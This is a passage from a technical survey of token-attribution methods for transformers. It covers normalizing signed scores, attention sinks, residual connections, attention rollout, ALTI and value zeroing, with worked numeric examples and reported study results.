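Clipping sets negative scores to zero, which gives the token with the most negative score the same score as a token with no effect. To compare attribution methods with human annotations, *Learning to Explain* (2026) excludes negative scores and then selects each method's top K tokens. With K = 2, this would select tokens 1 and 3 from the example, whereas ranking by absolute value would select tokens 1 and 2.

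Softmax preserves the order but loses the zero point. It gives token 2 a positive share of 17%, and adding 10 to all three scores would not change any of the shares. The shares also depend on the units. Multiplying every score by ten would raise token 1's share from 52% to 99%.

Rescaling absolute values to a 0 to 1 range loses the signs and always sets the weakest token to zero, even if its score is substantial. Every row then has the same minimum and maximum, so a reader cannot tell whether the original scores in a row differed widely or were almost equal.

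### When the sum approaches zero

Dividing by the sum becomes unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If token 3 in the example had a score of −0.09, the row would sum to 0.01 and the normalized scores would be (60, −50, −9). If its score were −0.11, the sum would be −0.01 and the normalized scores would be (−60, 50, 11). Changing the weakest score by 0.02 thus moves token 2, which has the most negative raw score, from last to first. Contribution weights avoid this reversal because their divisor is a squared length, which can't be negative, but they can still become very large when a head's vectors nearly cancel.

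Chen and colleagues limit the problem with a floor on the divisor. For scores $r_i$ they divide by

$$D=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)\cdot\max\Big(\Big|\sum_i r_i\Big|,\ \beta\sum_i|r_i|\Big)$$

With their usual setting of $\beta = 0.8$, the divisor for the original row is 0.96 instead of 0.2, and the scores become (0.63, −0.52, 0.10). They sum to 0.21, so most of the total is lost.

The floor can break conservation, but it makes the final ranking usable. The method passes credit backward through GPT-2 in many steps, and without a floor a single inflated row can outweigh everything else. Chen and colleagues tested 15 short prompts and counted how often removing the highest-ranked tokens first reduced the predicted word's probability more than removing the lowest-ranked first. Without a floor, this happened for 53% of prompts, which is about chance. With a floor, it happened for all 15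 at every tested value of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 2. When $\beta$ is above 1, the floor always exceeds the actual sum, so the shares never add up to one. The test is small, but it suggests that a method can rank tokens well without satisfying conservation at each step.

A negative total can distort a ranking even if the analyst never divides by it. AttnLRP distributes the value of the output among the tokens, and GPT-2's raw logits are around −100. When Chen and colleagues used the raw logit as the output, the scores summed to a negative number in 99.5% of cases, and the method passed the same removal test in only 6%. A result so far below chance means the ranking was nearly backward. Subtracting the vocabulary's average logit, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, raised the pass rate to 99%.

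### Clipping negative scores to predict human gaze

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares four treatments of the same signed attributions. It uses CLIP models, which score how well a caption matches an image, and splits each score into contributions from each pairing of a word with an image patch. The 18 images came from a 1999 eye-tracking study by Altmann and Kamide. When people in that study heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before hearing it named, whereas when they heard "the boy will move", they looked at several movable objects.

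Shankar and colleagues measured a model's preference as the attribution on the target object minus the average on the other objects. The effect in the table is how much stronger this preference was after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move", before the sentence named the object.

| Treatment | Effect across four models | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.42 to 0.23 | 0 |
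| Set negatives to zero | 0.23 to 0.32 | 4 |
| Shift the lowest score to zero | 0.10 to 0.26 | 3 |
| Softmax | 0.001 to 0.002 | 2 |

They concluded that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative, for this task. But clipping may not be the only reason for the improvement. According to the paper's main text, the clipping method also scales each image's scores to sum to one, while the formula in the appendix includes only the clipping.

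The results for shifting also suggest that the printed formula omits a step. The formula subtracts the average score of the other objects from the target's score, so adding the same number to every score should not change the effects. But shifted and raw scores gave different effects, so the calculation must have included something else, perhaps the same scaling. If so, part of the benefit may come from giving every image equal weight, as row normalization does for positions, rather than from discarding negative scores.

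Shankar and colleagues also based their choice of clipping on the same 18 images they used for their main result, and they excluded a fifth model because it gave the target a negative score. Agreement with human gaze tests only whether scores are plausible, not whether the negative ones misdescribed what the models computed.

### Comparing components over a whole dataset

Divisors can also differ between the sources of influence. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts and measured how strongly each part affects later ones. For a source $c_1$ and a target $c_2$, they add up the attributions over the dataset to get $A(c_1 \to c_2)$ and then compute

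$$\hat A(c_1\to c_2)=\frac{A(c_1\to c_2)}{G(c_1)\cdot \mathrm{RMS}(c_2)}$$

$G(c_1)$ is the source's causal importance summed over all tokens, an estimate of how much the model depended on that part. $\mathrm{RMS}(c_2)$ is the typical size of the target's activation.

Dividing by the RMS makes different targets comparable but cannot reorder the sources of a given target, because they all share the same RMS. Dividing by $G$ can reorder them because $G$ differs between sources. Suppose one source is fully important on 1,000 tokens and contributes 0.1 each time, while another is fully important on 10 tokens and contributes 2 each time. The first has the larger total, 100 versus 20, but after division by $G$ the second has the larger score, 2 versus 0.1. The raw total is better for finding what usually drives the target, while the divided score is better for measuring how strongly a source acts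 when it is important.

Attributions can also cancel when Bushnaq and colleagues add them over many texts, so they compute a second version that replaces the target's activation with its absolute value. This prevents cancellation when a source raises the target's activation where it is positive and lowers it where it is negative. But a source that strengthens the target in some texts and weakens it in others can still have a total near zero.

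## Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive much attention but add little to the output. They account for much of the gap between attention weights and scores that include the value vectors. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and similar models. Sinks also form at punctuation and, in image models, at background patches.

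### Why heads need somewhere to put attention

Softmax makes the weights in each row sum to one, even at positions where the head has nothing useful to retrieve. If the head spread its attention evenly there, it would add the average of all the value vectors. It can avoid this by putting nearly all its attention on one token with a short value vector. With $s$ as the weight on a sink at position 1, the head's output is

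$$o_i = s\,\tilde v_1 + (1-s)\sum_{j>1} p_{ij}\tilde v_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-s}$$

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, treat the sink's term as zero and point out that $1-s$, where $s$ is the sink's share of the attention, then works as a gate. The head passes on 2% of what it would otherwise add at a position where the sink gets 0.98 of the attention, and 80% where the sink gets 0.20.

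A head could also produce a near-zero output by letting several vectors cancel, but not once most of its attention is on one token. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the output is no longer than $\delta$ and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

$$\lVert \tilde v_{\text{sink}}\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

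For example, with $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V = 1$, the sink's vector can be at most 0.16 long. Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to output zero for inputs with a certain feature and to copy all other inputs. In every run, the head learned to use a sink with a value vector close to zero.

Su and colleagues call this explanation the no-op ("no operation") theory. The best evidence for it is that sinks shrink or disappear when researchers remove the requirement that weights sum to one.

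### Large activations and constant biases

The no-op theory explains why a sink is useful, but not how a model directs attention to it. According to Su and colleagues, a few unusually large weights in feedforward blocks produce extreme values in a few dimensions of the hidden vector at certain tokens. These values align each such token's key with most queries, so the token gets a high attention weight, while its value vector stays short. In one model with 6,144 small feedforward networks, removing the three that produced the most extreme values made the sinks collapse and the model's output repetitive.

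This chain may not occur in every model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to three components: a learned bias in the queries, the first feedforward block's processing of position information, and the structure of the key matrix. Other models that lack one of these components still have sinks.

A third explanation is that the sink acts as a constant bias. Su and colleagues report that a sink adds nearly the same vector at every position and for every input. When researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit learned key and value to supply this bias, the large activations and the sink disappeared.

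When every text given to a decoder-only model begins with the same marker, part of this result follows from the architecture. The first position can attend only to itself, so its value vector in each layer is the same for every text, and only the attention weight on that vector varies.

### How far weights and contributions diverge

Mudarisov and colleagues say the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. However, the median ratios for their five models range from 0.05 to 0.30, so it can be up to 20 times shorter.

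Switching from attention weights to norms does not always remove the bright first column from an attribution matrix. When Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector, the first token ranked highest more often than any other token in about 60% of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B and 51% of those of Gemma-7B. A token with a short vector can still rank highest if its weight is large enough. For example, a token with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.2 scores 0.14, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1 scores 0.1.

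Cunningham and Cirone also give a norm-based score for the first token of web texts, shown here next to its attention and contribution weights:

| Score | LLaMA-1B | LLaMA-3B | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm-based score | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

They write that including direction lowers the first token's score further in all models, but in the 1-billion-parameter model its contribution weight is higher than its norm-based score. The two scores may also have different units. The norm-based formula does not divide by a total, so its entries are average lengths, while contribution weights are shares.

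The sink's measured contribution also depends on which output is used. If a head puts all its attention on the sink, its output is the sink's vector, so the sink's contribution weight within that head is 1 no matter how short the vector is. Cunningham and Cirone report lower figures because they use the output of the whole attention block, to which such a head adds little.

### Sinks in vision-language models

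Vision-language models convert an image into tokens and process them together with text. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten of these models on questions about small objects in large images. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image. The table covers the seven models with strong image sinks, each at the layer where those sinks were strongest. The last two columns give the length of the sinks' contribution divided by the length of the head's output.

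| Model | Image sinks' share of in-image attention | Image sinks' contribution | Text sink's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

In the first four models, image sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch because the attention figure covers only the image, while the output also includes the text. The text sink alone took 49% to 74% of the question's attention in these models, so the whole image received about half at most. Other measurements confirm that the image sinks added little. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long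 as the median image token's, and removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction (the cosine with the original output was at least 0.98).

The text sink's value vector was about as short as those of the image sinks, but it supplied 38% to 66% of the output's length. A short vector can contribute this much when the output is also short.

In the Gemma-4 models, the image sinks dominated the output. Most Gemma-4 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the text sink was too far back for the question to attend to it. A few image tokens became sinks instead, but their value vectors had ordinary lengths. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image so that the whole prompt fit in the window, the image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. A column with high attention can therefore belong to a token that contributes almost nothing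 to the output in one model and to the main source of the output in another.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the sinks' keys attract the attention. In every model with strong image sinks, these keys pointed in a direction similar to that of the text sink's key. When the researchers copied that key to eight random image tokens in the first four models, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the in-image attention. The language model seems to matter more than the vision component. Image sinks received 2% of the in-image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same vision encoder but a different language model.

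### Passive store or active opposition

The passive view is that a sink only stores attention the head does not need, so its value vector should be unnecessary. Fu and colleagues tested this by setting the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models and averaging the scores on nine benchmarks.

| Heads in which the value was zero | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.36 | 66.91 |
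| Heads that give the first token over 75% of their attention | 70.38 | 67.09 |
| All heads | 64.10 | 65.90 |

Zeroing the first token's value in all heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.4 to 50.3, although Fu and colleagues call the loss negligible. The view that sinks are passive fits the heads with strong sinks, but in other heads the first token's value seems to matter.

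Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the first token's projected value vector and those of later tokens averaged about −0.2, while later tokens' vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found cosines of −0.1 to −0.2 in their five models and interpret the sink as a learned subtraction. The evidence that the first token's vector points partly opposite to the others is strong, but the function of this opposition is less clear.

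Cunningham and Cirone model the length of a head's output as

$$\lVert o_i\rVert \approx \sqrt{s^2\lVert\tilde v_1\rVert^2 + 2s(1-s)\gamma + (1-s)^2\kappa^2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the length of the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, and $\gamma$ is the inner product of that average with the sink's vector. The output is shortest when

$$s = \frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{\kappa^2-2\gamma+\lVert\tilde v_1\rVert^2}$$

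They reason that if the sink were only a place to store attention, the output should be shortest when the sink gets all of it. In their measurements, the output was shortest well before that point.

But an intermediate minimum does not require opposition. Suppose the sink's vector has length 0.2, and the other vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another. If the head spreads its remaining attention over many of these other vectors, $\kappa^2$ is about 0.2.

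| Cosine between the sink and other tokens | Sink weight at the minimum | Output length at the minimum | Output length at $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The minimum is below 1 even when the sink is perpendicular to the other tokens. If the sink points against them, the output is even shorter and the minimum occurs at a lower sink weight, but most of the reduction comes from the sink's short vector.

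Cunningham and Cirone offer two interventions as evidence that the opposition matters. In one, the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose steadily as they shrank the first token's value vector. They shrank it in whole layers, so the increase may have come partly from heads without a strong sink, as in Qwen3-8B.

Cunningham and Cirone also plotted head outputs with and without the sink's vector. Short outputs lay outside a cone containing 90% of the other tokens' vectors when the sink was included, and inside it when the sink was removed. They interpret the outputs inside the cone as noise that the sink normally cancels. But without the sink, the output is a positively weighted sum of the other tokens' vectors, and adding vectors from one cone gives another vector in that cone. The plot would therefore look much the same for any sink vector that points outside the cone, whatever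 its function.

Neither intervention distinguishes suppression from a constant bias. Zeroing the sink's vector removes both its opposition to other tokens and a fixed offset that later layers may depend on, and losing either could raise perplexity. Both explanations could also be true, since a constant vector can oppose most of what other tokens contribute. A more informative test would separately remove the part of the sink's vector that opposes the other tokens and the part perpendicular to them, then compare the effects on perplexity.

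Fesser and colleagues ran a related test on vision transformers. Zeroing a sink's value vector changed little when the vector was very short, but substantially changed the model's final representations when the vector was of ordinary length. Replacing one of these ordinary-length sink vectors with the same head's sink vector from another image did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary token's vector. These sinks therefore seem to supply a roughly constant vector. The test does not show whether the vector's direction matters because it opposes content, since the replacement may oppose content just as much.

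### What an analyst loses by deleting the column

Analysts often delete the sink's column and divide each row by the sum of its remaining weights, which makes the other tokens easier to see. Cunningham and Cirone report that in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely they spread, was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. These values are equivalent to even attention over about 3 and 14 tokens.

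As with any row normalization, the remaining tokens in a row keep their order. But the gate $1-s$ disappears, so a head that was nearly off counts as much as an active one. The example below adds the attention of two heads at one position.

| | Sink | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Head 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total, original weights | 1.18 | 0.318 | 0.502 |
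| Head 1, renormalized | | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Head 2, renormalized | | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Total, renormalized | | 1.275 | 0.725 |

Deleting the sink column and renormalizing multiplies head 1's remaining weights by 50 and head 2's by 1.25, which moves token A ahead of token B. Deleting the column without renormalizing keeps B first and preserves the sink's gating effect on each head. Both methods omit the sink's own vector, so the remaining terms no longer add up to the head's output.

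The renormalized weights are those the head would have used if it could not attend to the sink. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) derives the general rule that adding $\log\eta$ to the sink's score before the softmax has the same effect as multiplying its weight by $\eta$ and renormalizing the row. The model never ran with the renormalized weights, and they can produce a very different output. Fesser and colleagues found that, for the vision sinks with very short vectors, removing attention to the sink did substantially more damage than zeroing its value.

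In vision-language models, the effect of removing sinks also depends on which tokens the attention is renormalized over. Zhang and colleagues edited the keys of the image sinks so that the sinks no longer attracted attention. In the four models with strong image sinks and no sliding window, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21, while the object the question asked about gained none. An analyst who deletes the image sinks and renormalizes over the image alone would therefore credit the remaining image tokens with attention that mostly went to the text sink in this experiment.

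Removing sinks is still useful for finding relevant content. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B's attention map to choose which part of an image to enlarge. The chosen region missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and 10% after the key edit. Deleting bright tokens from the finished map worked less well. In the three models with strong image sinks and a Qwen3 language model, the most-attended token was on the object in 17% to 20% of cases after deletion, compared with 39% to 66% after the key edit. In the three models with weak image sinks, deletion removed relevant content, because 25% to 86% of the tokens above the deletion threshold were on the object.

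### Models without sinks

Some newer designs give attention heads another way to contribute almost nothing to the output. Fu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-OSS as models that add a learned logit to the softmax denominator. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested such a logit in a model with 124 million parameters. Attention to the first position fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, and the length of that position's value vector rose from 0.42 to 0.99 times the average for later positions. The spare attention moved to the added logit, which has no column in the matrix.

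Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 instead multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues found no sink in Qwen3-Next's attention maps, but in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, models with only a gate kept a sink at the first position. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating eliminated the sinks with very short vectors but raised the number of sinks with ordinary vectors from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

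Other designs modify or replace the softmax. Su and colleagues report that adding 1 to the denominator cut the first token's attention from 65% to 3.3%. Sinks did not form with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently. They also did not form in 340-million-parameter models that used Softpick, a function whose weights need not sum to one.

Row-normalized matrices from any of these models can hide how little a head contributed. With a learned logit or a modified softmax, a low row total can mean that the head was nearly off, and dividing by that total removes this information. In gated models, the rows sum to one whatever the gate's value, so an analyst has to multiply each row by the gate to see how much the head contributed.

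## Residual connections and the combination of layers

The residual connection carries each position's earlier vector past the attention block, so a matrix built from head outputs alone can overstate how much that position depended on other tokens. Extending the matrix to a whole block, and then to a stack of layers, also requires choosing how much credit to give the residual connection.

### How much one layer mixes

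Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended norm-based scores to the whole attention block of BERT and RoBERTa. These models add the heads' outputs to the residual vector $x_i$ and then apply LayerNorm to the sum. Let $u_{ij}$ be what token j adds to that sum through all heads, with $x_i$ included when j = i, and let $u_i$ be the sum itself. Then

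$$t_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij} - \mu(u_{ij})}{\sigma(u_i)} \odot \gamma, \qquad y_i = \sum_j t_{ij} + \beta$$

where $y_i$ is the block's output. All the terms share the divisor $\sigma(u_i)$, so they add up exactly, although holding that divisor fixed hides each token's own effect on it.

To measure how much comes from other tokens, Kobayashi and colleagues computed the context-mixing ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \sum_{j\neq i} t_{ij}\rVert}{\lVert \sum_{j\neq i} t_{ij}\rVert + \lVert t_{ii}\rVert}$$

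They also computed versions of this ratio that leave out parts of the block. The table gives averages in percent over all positions and layers on Wikipedia text.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with half the credit given to the residual | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weighted vectors and residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
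| Weighted vectors, residual and LayerNorm | 18.8 | 16.2 |

An analyst could thus report that other tokens supply 97% or 19% of the same layer's result. The second figure is low because BERT-base's value and output matrices shorten a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length, its heads give much of their attention to tokens with short vectors, and the LayerNorm gain weakens the attention output further. Single positions in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. The ratio was higher for masked words in the middle and later layers, at 19% to 30%, as expected, since the model has to infer those words from their context. The average ratio was also higher in smaller models, at 37% in BERT-tiny compared with 15% in BERT-large.

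*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that the residual vector is itself a mixture, because earlier layers have already added information from other tokens. The model as a whole can therefore mix tokens heavily even if the ratio is low in every layer. If other positions supplied 18.8% in each of 12 layers and none of a token's original content came back, the token's own share would fall to $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%. The ratio is correct for a single layer, but it does not measure how much of the final vector comes from each input token.

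### Closeness to the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the decomposition into vectors $t_{ij}$ but replaced their length with their closeness to the output. They gave two reasons. Length ignores direction, and a few dimensions of the hidden vectors have such large values that they dominate any measure that squares the entries. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), uses the L1 norm instead, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries:

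$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ik}\rVert_1\right)}$$

A token scores highly if its vector alone is close to the output, and scores zero if its vector is further from the output than the zero vector is. Dividing each score by the row's total makes each row sum to one.

The four vectors from the earlier example of a single head add up to (0.8, 0.1), which has an L1 norm of 0.9.

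| Token | Vector | Distance to output | 0.9 minus distance | ALTI | Norm-based score | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| B | (0, 0.9) | 1.6 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| C | (0.7, 0) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| D | (0, −0.8) | 1.7 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.12 |

ALTI ranks C first, as contribution weights do, but it cannot distinguish B, which slightly supports the output, from D, which opposes it. It can also penalize a vector for being too long. If the vectors (3, 0) and (−2, 0) add up to (1, 0), both are further from the output than the zero vector is, so both scores are clipped to zero and the formula divides zero by zero. This failure should be rare when one residual vector dominates the sum, as it usually does in BERT.

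### Recomputing the block without one value

The decompositions above stop before the feedforward block, which is not linear and so does not split into one term per token. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* gets around this by intervention. Its method, value zeroing, sets token j's value vector to zero in every head while the layer computes position i. The attention weights stay the same, and the rest of the layer, including the feedforward block, runs again. The score is the cosine distance between the two results:

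$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde x_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde x_i\right)$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the layer's original output and $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ the output without token j's value.

This measures the effect on the whole layer, but it no longer satisfies conservation, and redundant tokens can all score low, as they can under masking. The residual connection also stays intact, so the entry for a position's influence on itself covers only what that position contributed through attention, not the vector that bypassed the heads.

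*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word determines a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do", not "does". In BERT, value zeroing gave these decisive words more credit than the other layer-by-layer scores based on attention or vector length did. It also tended to give them more credit in the layers from which a separate classifier could better tell whether the missing word was singular or plural. The rank correlation across layers was 0.65 before fine-tuning and 0.64 after, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for norm-based scores of the heads alone.

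### Multiplying the layers

To trace a vector back to the words of the text, an analyst has to combine the matrices of all layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which averages each layer's attention weights over heads to get a matrix $W^{(l)}$, mixes it with the identity matrix, and multiplies the results:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

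Each entry of R is the sum of the weights of all paths from one input token to one final position, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps. Every row of R still sums to one.

The factor of one half in $0.5W + 0.5I$ comes from row normalization. Abnar and Zuidema wrote the layer's update as $(W + I)$ times the hidden vectors. Each row of $W + I$ sums to two, so they divided by two. Their formula treats a value vector as a copy of the hidden vector and leaves out the value and output matrices, which shorten it.

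Setting the residual share to one half has a large effect because the share is applied in every layer. Suppose a token places 0.9 of its attention on an earlier token and 0.1 on itself in each of 12 layers, while the earlier token attends only to itself. With a residual share of $\rho$, the token keeps $\rho + 0.1(1-\rho)$ of its own credit in each layer.

| Residual share | Own credit kept per layer | Own share after 12 layers | Top-ranked token |
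|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.08% | Earlier token |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 9% | Earlier token |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 32% | Earlier token |
| 0.95 | 0.955 | 58% | The token itself |

Raising the residual share from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the token's own share about 400-fold, and a residual share above roughly 0.94 changes which token ranks first. Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that 0.5 is too low for BERT-base. Based on attention weights alone, other tokens contribute 97.1%, and a residual share of about 0.81 would reduce this to the measured 18.8%. This conversion is rough because the measured figure is a ratio of lengths, not a share of credit, and it varies between layers.

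Decoder-only models add another distortion. Their first position can attend only to itself, so credit that reaches it never leaves. If every later position gives the first token 0.7 of its attention, rollout with equal weights for attention and the residual connection assigns that token $1 - 0.65^{12}$, or 99.4%, of the credit after 12 layers. An attention sink can therefore receive almost all the credit even though it adds little to any output. Abnar and Zuidema worked with models without a causal mask, but they warned that rollout would favor initial tokens in a decoder and recommended first normalizing for the number of positions each token can attend to.

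They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from a position to an input token. A path then counts for as much as its smallest weight rather than the product of its weights. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to regression models and interprets the product R as a summary of the information exchanged through attention, not as the exact evolution of the hidden states. This interpretation doesn't claim that R shows where a final vector's content came from, which rollout can't establish without measuring the vectors.

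### What the faithfulness tests found

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the predicted probability. At the last layer, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents one word, reached 0.69, so most of the improvement over last-layer raw attention was available without combining layers.

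Rollout did poorly in the deletion tests that Ferrando and colleagues ran on BERT classifiers. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Method | SST comprehensiveness | SST sufficiency | IMDb comprehensiveness | IMDb sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| Norms of block vectors, multiplied across layers | 0.134 | 0.180 | 0.148 | 0.115 |
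| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

Rollout, norms and ALTI all multiply one matrix per layer, so their results differ because the matrix entries differ. Norms and ALTI start from the same vectors. When Ferrando and colleagues replaced ALTI's L1 norm with the Euclidean norm that the norms method uses, its comprehensiveness on SST was still 0.300, so most of its lead comes from measuring closeness to the output and little from using the L1 norm. ALTI had the best comprehensiveness across all the models and datasets they tested, and the best or equal-best sufficiency.

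ALTI did less well in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, where it was slightly worse than the norms of the heads on the pre-trained model and better only after fine-tuning. The paper also multiplied the layers' scores and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each word, this time on BERT's predictions of masked words.

| Method | Rank correlation, pre-trained | Rank correlation, fine-tuned |
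|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms, heads only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual and LayerNorm | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing did best, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak. The norms did worse when they covered more of the block, perhaps because the residual connection then gave most of the credit to the masked position itself. A more complete decomposition describes the layer's arithmetic more accurately, but it does not necessarily rank the input words better. All these figures come from small BERT-era encoder models, so the methods may compare differently on current language models.

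### Pruned routes and contributions to a logit

Rollout and ALTI give every path some credit. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) instead extracts a small graph of important paths. The algorithm starts from the final vector at one position and works backward. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum of vectors from heads, the feedforward block and the residual connection, and the ALTI formula gives each of these a share. The algorithm keeps the connections whose share exceeds a threshold, moves to the vectors they came from, and repeats.

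The threshold applies to each step separately, so at 0.04 a path with two steps of 0.05 stays, although the product of its steps is only 0.0025. The same threshold removes thirty connections of 0.03 into one vector, although together they supply 90% of it. The result can also depend on whether the threshold is applied before or after the heads are summed. If 12 heads each carry a share of 0.03 from the same token, that token supplies 0.36 in total, but a threshold applied to single heads removes it. Ferrando and Voita applied the threshold to single heads and then renormalized what remained, though they saw no significant difference from the alternative. They also point out that feedforward blocks tend to score higher than heads because the method does not split the blocks into smaller parts.

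Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that other researchers had found by activation patching, which reruns a model with some internal values taken from a contrasting prompt. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2, the routes included the attention heads that patching had identified, along with several others that were active on almost every prompt. Subtracting the results for contrasting prompts removed these general-purpose heads. Their method processed 50 examples in 5 seconds, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

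The routes start from a whole vector rather than a particular word's score. Chen and colleagues note that the resulting token scores are never negative and do not depend on the target word. In the example, the routes are therefore the same for "Mary" and "John" and cannot explain why the model preferred one name to the other.

ALTI-Logit, a later variant of ALTI, addresses this by starting from one word's logit. It calculates how much each vector that attention moved to the final position raised or lowered that logit, then divides this amount among the input tokens using the ALTI matrices of the earlier layers. Suppose one vector raises the logit by 2, and ALTI traces 70% of it to token 1 and 30% to token 2. Another lowers the logit by 1, and ALTI traces 20% of it to token 1 and 80% to token 2. Token 1 then gets 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 and token 2 gets 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The signs describe the effect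 on the logit, but ALTI-Logit still traces the vectors through earlier layers using clipped, non-negative shares.

Chen and colleagues keep the signs at every step by passing the logit's credit backward in signed shares, using the floored divisor described earlier. At each head, they divide the credit equally among the query, key and value. This split is arbitrary, but they report stable results across such choices, which nobody has shown for rollout's half-and-half split. Like Ferrando and Voita, they found components that received high credit whatever the prompt. These were in GPT-2's first layer, and Chen and colleagues identified them by comparing prompts with and without the task.

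### Normalized edges in attribution graphs

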